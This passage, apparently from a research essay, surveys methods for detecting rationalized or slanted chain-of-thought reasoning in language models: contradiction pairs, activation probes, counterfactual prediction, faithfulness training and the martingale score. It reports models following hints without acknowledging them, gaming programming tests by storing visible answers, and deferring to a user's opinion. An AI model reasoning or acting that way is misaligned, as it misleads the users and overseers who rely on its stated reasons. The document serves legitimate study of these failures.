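Contradictions can reveal rationalization even when researchers haven't planted a cause for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tests for them with 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of them, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

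Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

Among production models, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% with it. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may differ.

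Thinking longer didn't always help, because with a larger thinking budget Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes invented reasons to answer questions it had declined with a smaller one. Allowing "N/A" as an answer slightly reduced the contradictions in most models.

The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, so that it reasons honestly from different evidence. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because the errors are systematic. Consistent answers don't prove faithfulness, because a model could settle every comparison before reasoning and justify each answer afterwards without ever contradicting itself.

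### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for the verdict before the model writes anything. A language model represents the text it has read as lists of numbers called *activations*. The tester trains a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. Researchers usually report the probe's success as AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

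In Cox and colleagues' experiments, AUC was above 0.99 for all five models on the judgments of social acceptability. On the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

They then altered the model's activations as it wrote, adding the pattern the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, and more often than a random change of the same size did. Some of the arguments changed to match the new answer. In one, a model asserted that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to call a sentence about him plausible. In other cases, the argument stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it. But the researchers also altered the activations as the model gave its answer, so some reversals may have bypassed the reasoning. On the one reasoning model they tried, they had some success in predicting the answer but little in changing it.

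Predicting a model's answer early isn't enough to show rationalization. Anyone can predict that a careful person will condemn stealing from a blind beggar, and deliberation would lead to the same verdict. A successful probe is stronger evidence of rationalization when it detects an influence that should not decide the question.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used hints to look for that kind of influence. They call the result motivated reasoning, though most of it would count as rationalization here because the hint determined the answer. Probes applied before three small models began to reason predicted whether a hint would change the answer, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82, even though the researchers had excluded responses that mentioned the hint. These early probes were about as good as GPT-5 nano, which read the full chain of thought, at telling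 whether a hint had caused an answer that agreed with it. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning were better than GPT-5 nano.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. They gave Opus three tools that describe the model's activations in words or as labeled features, but none made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone did.

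The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their probes on labeled examples of the failure they wanted to find, and compared them with a fairly weak reader. Karvonen and colleagues used general-purpose tools, a stronger reader, and behavior whose causes nobody had planted. A developer can therefore probably build a detector for a known hint, but has less reason to expect a detector to find whatever inclined a model toward rent control.

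### Predicting the answer to an altered question

If a chain of thought gives the real reasons for an answer, it should help a reader predict what the model will say when those reasons change. The tester shows a reader the reasoning and an altered question, asks them to predict the model's answer, and then puts the altered question to the model. A second reader who sees only the original answer provides a baseline.

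Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a language model as the reader who predicts a model's answers. On altered versions of questions about justice, seeing the reasoning improved the reader's accuracy by only 1.5 points over the baseline. The reasoning may have left out what mattered, or the reader may have been unable to use it. High accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, because a reader may already know how models tend to answer.

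Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. The method measures how often a behavior occurs, so it works even when nobody knows the correct answer.

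### A dilemma with no correct answer

Suppose a patient learns that he carries the gene for an untreatable brain disease. His sister, who is planning to have children, has a 50% chance of carrying it too. He forbids his doctor to tell her. Should the doctor tell her anyway?

The table gives invented counts for a model that answers each version 100 times. The model may also answer that either choice is acceptable, but in this example it never does.

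| Version | Attempts that favor telling her |
|---|---|
| Original question, with reasoning | 62 |
| Original question, answer only | 60 |
| User adds, "I think the doctor should tell her" | 88 |
| User adds, "I think the doctor should keep quiet" | 37 |
| Asked whether the doctor should *keep the result from* her | 43 |
| The disease is now treatable if caught early | 64 |

Accuracy can't be measured on a contested question, so the tester compares how often each verdict occurs with and without reasoning. With 100 attempts per version, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 points, so counts of 62 and 60 are effectively the same. Reasoning doesn't seem to change the overall balance of verdicts.

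*Altering the steps.* The tester first needs to know how often the model's verdict changes when its reasoning is left alone. If 7 of 100 verdicts change when the model answers again from the same chain of thought, and 9 change when one sentence is removed, the sentence made little difference. The tester can also substitute a good argument for the other side, since a contested question has no agreed wrong answer that an inserted mistake could lead to. If 70 verdicts then change, the model is following the argument it reads.

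*Planting a hint.* In Young's test, the hint always pointed to a wrong option, so following it was an error. Here neither verdict is an error, and an expert's opinion might be good evidence. The tester therefore plants opinions on both sides and checks whether the responses acknowledge their influence. When the user favors telling the sister, 26 more attempts agree. If these shares are accurate and only 10 responses acknowledge the influence of the user's opinion, then at least 16 were influenced without acknowledging it.

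*Reversing the question.* The model answers yes 62 times when asked about telling the sister and 57 times when asked about keeping the result from her. A consistent model's two totals would add up to 100, so the excess of 19 suggests a tendency to answer yes. This tendency is too small to meet Arcuschin and colleagues' threshold, which requires at least 15 of 20 answers to be the same, or 150 of 200 here. Offering "either is acceptable" as an answer matters on moral questions, because someone who thinks the doctor may do either can answer yes to both without being inconsistent.

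Before the model starts writing, its activations are the same in all 100 attempts because the prompt is the same, so a probe at that point can't tell which 62 will favor telling the sister. A tester therefore needs many different dilemmas, each labeled with the model's own usual verdict instead of a correct one.

*Changing a consideration* comes closest to the definition of deliberation. Suppose most of the 38 responses against telling the sister say that she could do nothing about the disease, but adding a treatment to the case leads only two more attempts to favor telling her. A reader would expect those verdicts to change, so the stated reason evidently didn't decide them.

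The model may now cite the patient's right to confidentiality instead. That could be a second sufficient reason, or the model could be doing what people in Haidt's study did when they dropped their objection about inbreeding and turned to emotional harm. The tester can check by removing that reason too, for instance by having the patient give permission. If the model still advises silence and gives another reason, rationalization is the better explanation. If it changes its advice, the two reasons together may have supported its original advice.

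### Training the reasoning to be faithful

Some of these tests can also serve as rewards. Hase and Potts turned the prediction test into *counterfactual simulation training*. The model answers a question and an altered version of it, and a second model reads the chain of thought for the original question and predicts the answer to the altered one. Training makes chains of thought more likely if they lead to correct predictions and less likely if they lead to wrong ones. When none leads to a correct prediction, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state what influenced it, and the researchers keep the new version if the second model then predicts correctly.

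This raised gpt-oss-120b's score for revealing the influence of planted hints by about 35 points. The score counts both missed influences and false confessions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On ordinary altered questions, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on some datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Hints *against* an option also remained a problem, and another model's score on them rose only from 53% to 57%.

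One test question was whether a woman had done wrong by eating the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The user said they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b also said no and justified this by calling the offense minor. After training, it argued that she had been inconsiderate and that the usual judgment would be yes, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and said no.

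The reasoning had become more faithful, but the verdict still depended on the user's opinion. Hase and Potts intended this, because their method rewards a model for disclosing what influenced it, not for choosing good influences.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change how the model learns instead of what it earns. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. They set three requirements:

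- *Sufficiency:* the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer, so the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- *Completeness:* once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A silent hint violates completeness because it affects the answer without passing through the text. One method discourages this without changing the rewards, by letting only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to updates to the model's parameters.

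They tested this on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. A small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it. Their methods made the model mention the hint much more often, and the one just described also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. On programming tasks, models still cheated by storing the answers to the visible tests, but most of the methods made their reasoning more likely to reveal it. In a third experiment, a model trained with their approach followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained model, but it kept acknowledging them while the normally trained model did so less and less.

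Jia and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming. On a contested question where the answer key always favors one verdict, such as a rent cap, training the model to make its answer depend on its reasoning could encourage slanted reasoning that does lead to that verdict. Like the loan officer in the nationality-swap test, such a model could pass the deletion and rewriting tests. A developer therefore also needs tests of the argument's slant, such as the martingale score, which checks whether a model's changes of opinion are predictable from its initial opinion.

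## Testing whether the reasoning leaned toward a conclusion

The shopkeepers' adviser would pass most faithfulness tests, because her slanted count produced her verdict and her memo could report that count accurately. To detect a slant, a tester has to make comparisons, such as between how a model treats welcome and unwelcome evidence, or between its starting and final opinions.

### Changes of mind that nobody can predict

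Suppose a reasoner thinks there is a 70% chance that a cap would lower rents, and is about to read a study of a kind that gets such questions right 80% of the time. The study will favor the cap with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it does, Bayes' rule raises her belief to 0.90, and if it doesn't, her belief falls to 0.37. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.70, her starting belief. She knows the study will change her belief, but the average change she expects is zero.

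This is the *martingale property*. If $b$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the change, then for every starting value $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b = p] = 0$$

A reasoner who expected to end up at 0.78 on average would already have reason to believe 0.78.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test that needs no answer key. They record a model's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions, then fit the line $\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \epsilon$. The score is the slope:

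$$\beta_1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta b,\, b)}{\text{Var}(b)}$$

For a rational reasoner, the slope is zero. The average change is zero at every starting belief, so $\mathbb{E}[\Delta b]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \cdot b]$ are both zero, and therefore so is the covariance, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \cdot b] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta b]\,\mathbb{E}[b]$.

Suppose a model's beliefs of 0.3 move to 0.22 on average, and its beliefs of 0.7 move to 0.78. The changes are −0.08 and +0.08, so the slope is 0.16 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4. Reasoning strengthens whichever view the model started with, moving its beliefs 40% farther from 0.5 on average.

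The test concerns how a model's belief changes during reasoning, not how similar its final belief is to its first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a high correlation between models' beliefs before and after a chain of thought, and interprets it as a sign that reasoning often rationalizes the initial belief. But a rational reasoner's beliefs would also be correlated, because most evidence is too weak to overturn a well-founded view.

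### Slants that the slope misses

A slope of zero does not prove that a model reasons fairly. The table compares four patterns.

| Pattern | 0.3 becomes | 0.7 becomes | Slope | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardens its first view | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Never changes its mind | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Always drifts toward yes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Moves halfway to certainty of yes | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

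A model trained to argue for a rent cap might follow either of the last two patterns. A developer should therefore word every question so that "yes" favors the same side, then check the average change as well as the slope.

The model that never changes its mind passes both checks. It would also pass a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), which compares the sum of a person's squared changes in belief with the fall in uncertainty, measured as $b(1-b)$. For a rational reasoner, the two are equal on average. A move from 0.7 to 0.78 has a square of 0.0064, but uncertainty falls by 0.0384, six times as much. A model that consistently made such moves would be growing confident with too little movement, the pattern that Augenblick and Rabin derive for strong confirmation bias. If the model never moves, both quantities are zero,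 so the developer has to give it new arguments and see whether it responds.

A positive slope can also come from good reasoning if the model's initial estimates are too cautious. Suppose that claims it initially rates at 70% are true 78% of the time. Good reasoning would then raise those estimates on average. A developer can check for this with forecasts, but not with claims that nobody can settle.

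Measurement error can also hide hardening. If the starting beliefs in the example are measured with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the final beliefs with independent errors, the expected slope falls from 0.4 to 0.12. The slope falls because overestimating a starting belief makes the change that follows look too low, and underestimating it makes the change look too high.

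### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested DeepSeek R1 and V3, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments to their views), and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned either in a chain of thought or by debating a copy of themselves.

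Each model worked under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to be critical of its prior opinion, and a prompt to emphasize only arguments for its existing belief.

With chains of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. In all 18 pairings of model and prompt, the score was higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasts. Under debate, this held for every pairing except DeepSeek R1 with the critical prompt.

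These scores are for a single reasoning step, and the effect can build up over several. If beliefs move away from 0.5 at the average rate for r/ChangeMyView, a belief of 0.70 reaches about 0.83 after five steps. At the average rate for forecasts, it reaches 0.74.

Asking for critical thinking made little difference. The average score across all setups was 0.072 with the critical prompt, 0.075 without instructions and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt. The one-sided prompt raised scores on forecasts, as it should if the measure works. But on paper reviews, three of the six models had negative scores with that prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher score means a more stubborn model.

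The best evidence for the measure is its link with forecasting error. Setups with scores further from zero tended to have larger Brier penalties, even after controlling for the model, prompt, subject and style of reasoning. For chain-of-thought forecasts, a score of zero went with a penalty slightly below 0.25, the penalty for always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 went with a penalty above 0.25. This counts against the explanation that the reasoning was correcting overcautious estimates, since that should have improved the forecasts. He and colleagues did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to show it.

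The main weakness is the measure of belief. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and gave its own probability after every step. The score therefore describes how the text changed GPT-4o's estimates, which might also reflect fixed views of its own. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so the ending could have influenced its rating of the beginning, which would raise the score even for a fair reasoner. Its ratings correlated well with those of two people (0.88 and 0.72), but each person rated at most 20 problems, and agreement on the level of belief doesn't guarantee agreement on the small changes between steps.

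DeepSeek R1's views hardened significantly less than those of the other models. It was the only one of the six trained to reason by reinforcement learning, but He and colleagues did not study that kind of training systematically. R1's rewards came largely from questions with checkable answers, so its result is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding contested conclusions.

### How a strong first answer shapes the reasoning

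Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point at which a first opinion enters. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions. A model's belief was the probability it gave each option when it answered without reasoning, and they measured the belief's strength by its *entropy*, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

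$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

With four options, entropy is 1 if the model gives each the same probability and about 0.12 if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each.

They then examined the reasoning separately from the answer the model based on it. Four larger models read each chain of thought and voted on which option it supported. If that option was wrong, the problem arose in the reasoning, and if the model answered with a different option, the problem arose afterwards. The same split would help a developer separate the effects of the gradient's reasoning term from those of its answer term.

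The main analysis looked at Mistral-7B on everyday questions. When the model's beliefs were stronger, its reasoning was shorter, explained the favored option more, gave fewer reasons to reject the others, and was more likely to support its original answer. When the model was confidently wrong, most of its errors came from the reasoning itself rather than from failing to follow it. Reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on mathematics, where a calculation can contradict a first guess.

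Reasoning can be short and one-sided without being biased, because an obvious answer needs little justification. Stronger evidence of bias is that Mistral tended to keep its confident answers even when they were wrong. Longer reasoning may reduce this bias in some models. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task, but turning on extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

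### Moral reasons before and after a decision

A developer can also compare the reasons a model gives before it commits to an answer with those it gives afterwards. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), using 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that can save only one of two groups. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the models' reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist, such as saving more lives, and half deontological (based on duties or rights), such as treating everyone equally. Its labels matched human ones fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

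| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequentialist reasons minus share of deontological ones | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| How often the model saved the larger group (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When the models decided before giving reasons, they appealed more to consequences but saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that the models based their decisions on associations learned in training, such as those with age or status, and then justified them by their consequences. Reasons given afterwards were also less closely related to the decisions, but this comparison was between models, so it can't establish why a model made any single choice.

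The models made different decisions in the two orders, so their reasons may differ partly because they were explaining different choices. A tester could avoid this by comparing only dilemmas on which a model reaches the same verdict in both orders. If its reasons still differ, at least one set is probably not the basis of the verdict.

### Matched evidence with opposite results

A tester can check directly for a double standard by giving a model the same evidence under two descriptions. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang (2026) gave four AI agents invented health records for 20,000 people and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, but the numbers were identical. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the more likely cause. GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful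 in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs.

That gap doesn't prove bias, because a reasoner with good grounds to think vaccines safe should demand more evidence of harm. Yang therefore looked at how the agents analyzed the data. In these data the harm was real, but adjusting for medical visits and medications recorded after the exposure could hide it. In a second set of data there was no harm, but the same mistaken adjustment could make it look as if there were. The table shows how often each agent based its answer on that adjustment.

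| Agent | Real harm: alcohol | Real harm: vaccine | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM used the adjustment more wherever it led to the answer they already favored. If they had simply believed that it suited vaccines better than alcohol, they would have used it more for vaccines in both sets of data. Yang calls the pattern they showed suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol often applied one fixed rule whatever the result, so a capable agent can avoid this pattern. Clearer instructions raised GLM's share of correct conclusions about the vaccine from 12% to 46%.

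To test a model's reasoning about rent control, a tester could describe twelve studies of invented towns, some with small samples, and ask the model which to set aside. In one version the small studies favor a rent cap, and in the other they oppose it. A model that distrusts small samples will set them aside in both versions, while a model that leans toward a conclusion would do so only when they contradict it. Nobody has measured how often this test would wrongly classify a fair model as biased, so the tester should first run each version twice to see how much the answers vary by chance.

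### A counterargument halfway through

A tester can measure responsiveness by interrupting the reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) let a model finish its chain of thought, cut the text at a chosen point, inserted new information and had the model continue. On a contested question, the tester could insert a strong argument against the side the model was favoring. This test requires control over the chain of thought, which the developers of most commercial models don't give outsiders.

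A model may fail to respond to new information for reasons unrelated to bias. Wu and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems, where there is no side to favor, and accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the new information came late. When it was inserted 30% of the way through the reasoning, about 80% of the errors arose because the model expressed doubt about the update and did not use it. The tester therefore needs a control, such as a relevant fact that favors neither side.

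A model also shouldn't pass just because it changes its mind. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option, without any social pressure. With reasoning turned off, the seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average.

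Simply counting changes of mind would therefore mislead. *FIGS* (2026) applied an existing measure, which treats every change of side as a fault, to 55 conversations in which a user brought valid new evidence. The measure recorded a change of side in 25 conversations, but a judge that considered the evidence found no fault in 14 of those.

On a contested question, the tester can compare how often sound and flawed arguments for each side change the verdict. Suppose that among attempts heading toward yes on the rent cap, a sound argument against it changes 15% of verdicts and a flawed one changes 10%. Among attempts heading toward no, a sound argument for the cap changes 45% and a flawed one 12%. The reasoning leans toward the cap, because the gap between sound and flawed arguments is 33 percentage points for arguments that favor the cap and only 5 for arguments that oppose it.

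Training a model to resist pushback may not solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user merely insisted they were wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 33 points less often, but it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence.

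A simpler check is to give the model all the arguments at the start and vary their order. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that order shouldn't affect a rational reasoner's final belief. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models kept their prior belief more often when the evidence supporting it came first. An order effect shows that something other than the content mattered, but the model might only be giving early text more weight.

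### A test sheet

The table combines these checks with the previous section's test, in which a tester removes or reverses the model's stated reasons. "Drift" means a nonzero slope or a nonzero average change.

| Stated reasons removed or reversed | Drift from the starting belief | Matched evidence | Inserted arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | None | Same standard | Sound ones work better than flawed ones, equally for both sides | Deliberation |
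| Verdict changes | Toward the first view or one side | Stricter for one side | Sound ones work mainly for one side | Slanted reasoning |
| Verdict stays, and new reasons replace each one removed | Any | Any | Sound ones have little effect | Rationalization |
| Verdict changes | None | Same standard | Sound and flawed ones work equally well | No verdict: the model may accept any argument |
| Verdict stays, but other stated reasons still support it | Little movement | Same standard | Little effect | No verdict: the case may be strong or the conclusion fixed |
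| Verdict changes | Toward the first view | Same standard | Sound ones work equally for both sides | No verdict: the starting beliefs may have been too cautious |

The adviser belongs in the second row, because she deliberated with a double standard. The loan officer trained to approve Canadians belongs in the third, because an applicant's finances hardly affected its recommendation. Any combination not listed also counts as "no verdict" until further tests explain the conflict.

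Using several checks increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of the four wrongly flags 5% of fair models, independently of the others, about 19% of fair models will fail at least one. A developer should therefore choose the thresholds in advance. The developer should also try the sheet on the same model under two prompts, one that asks it to weigh both sides and one that tells it to defend a particular side. If the sheet gives the same result for both, it isn't sensitive enough to measure the effect of training.
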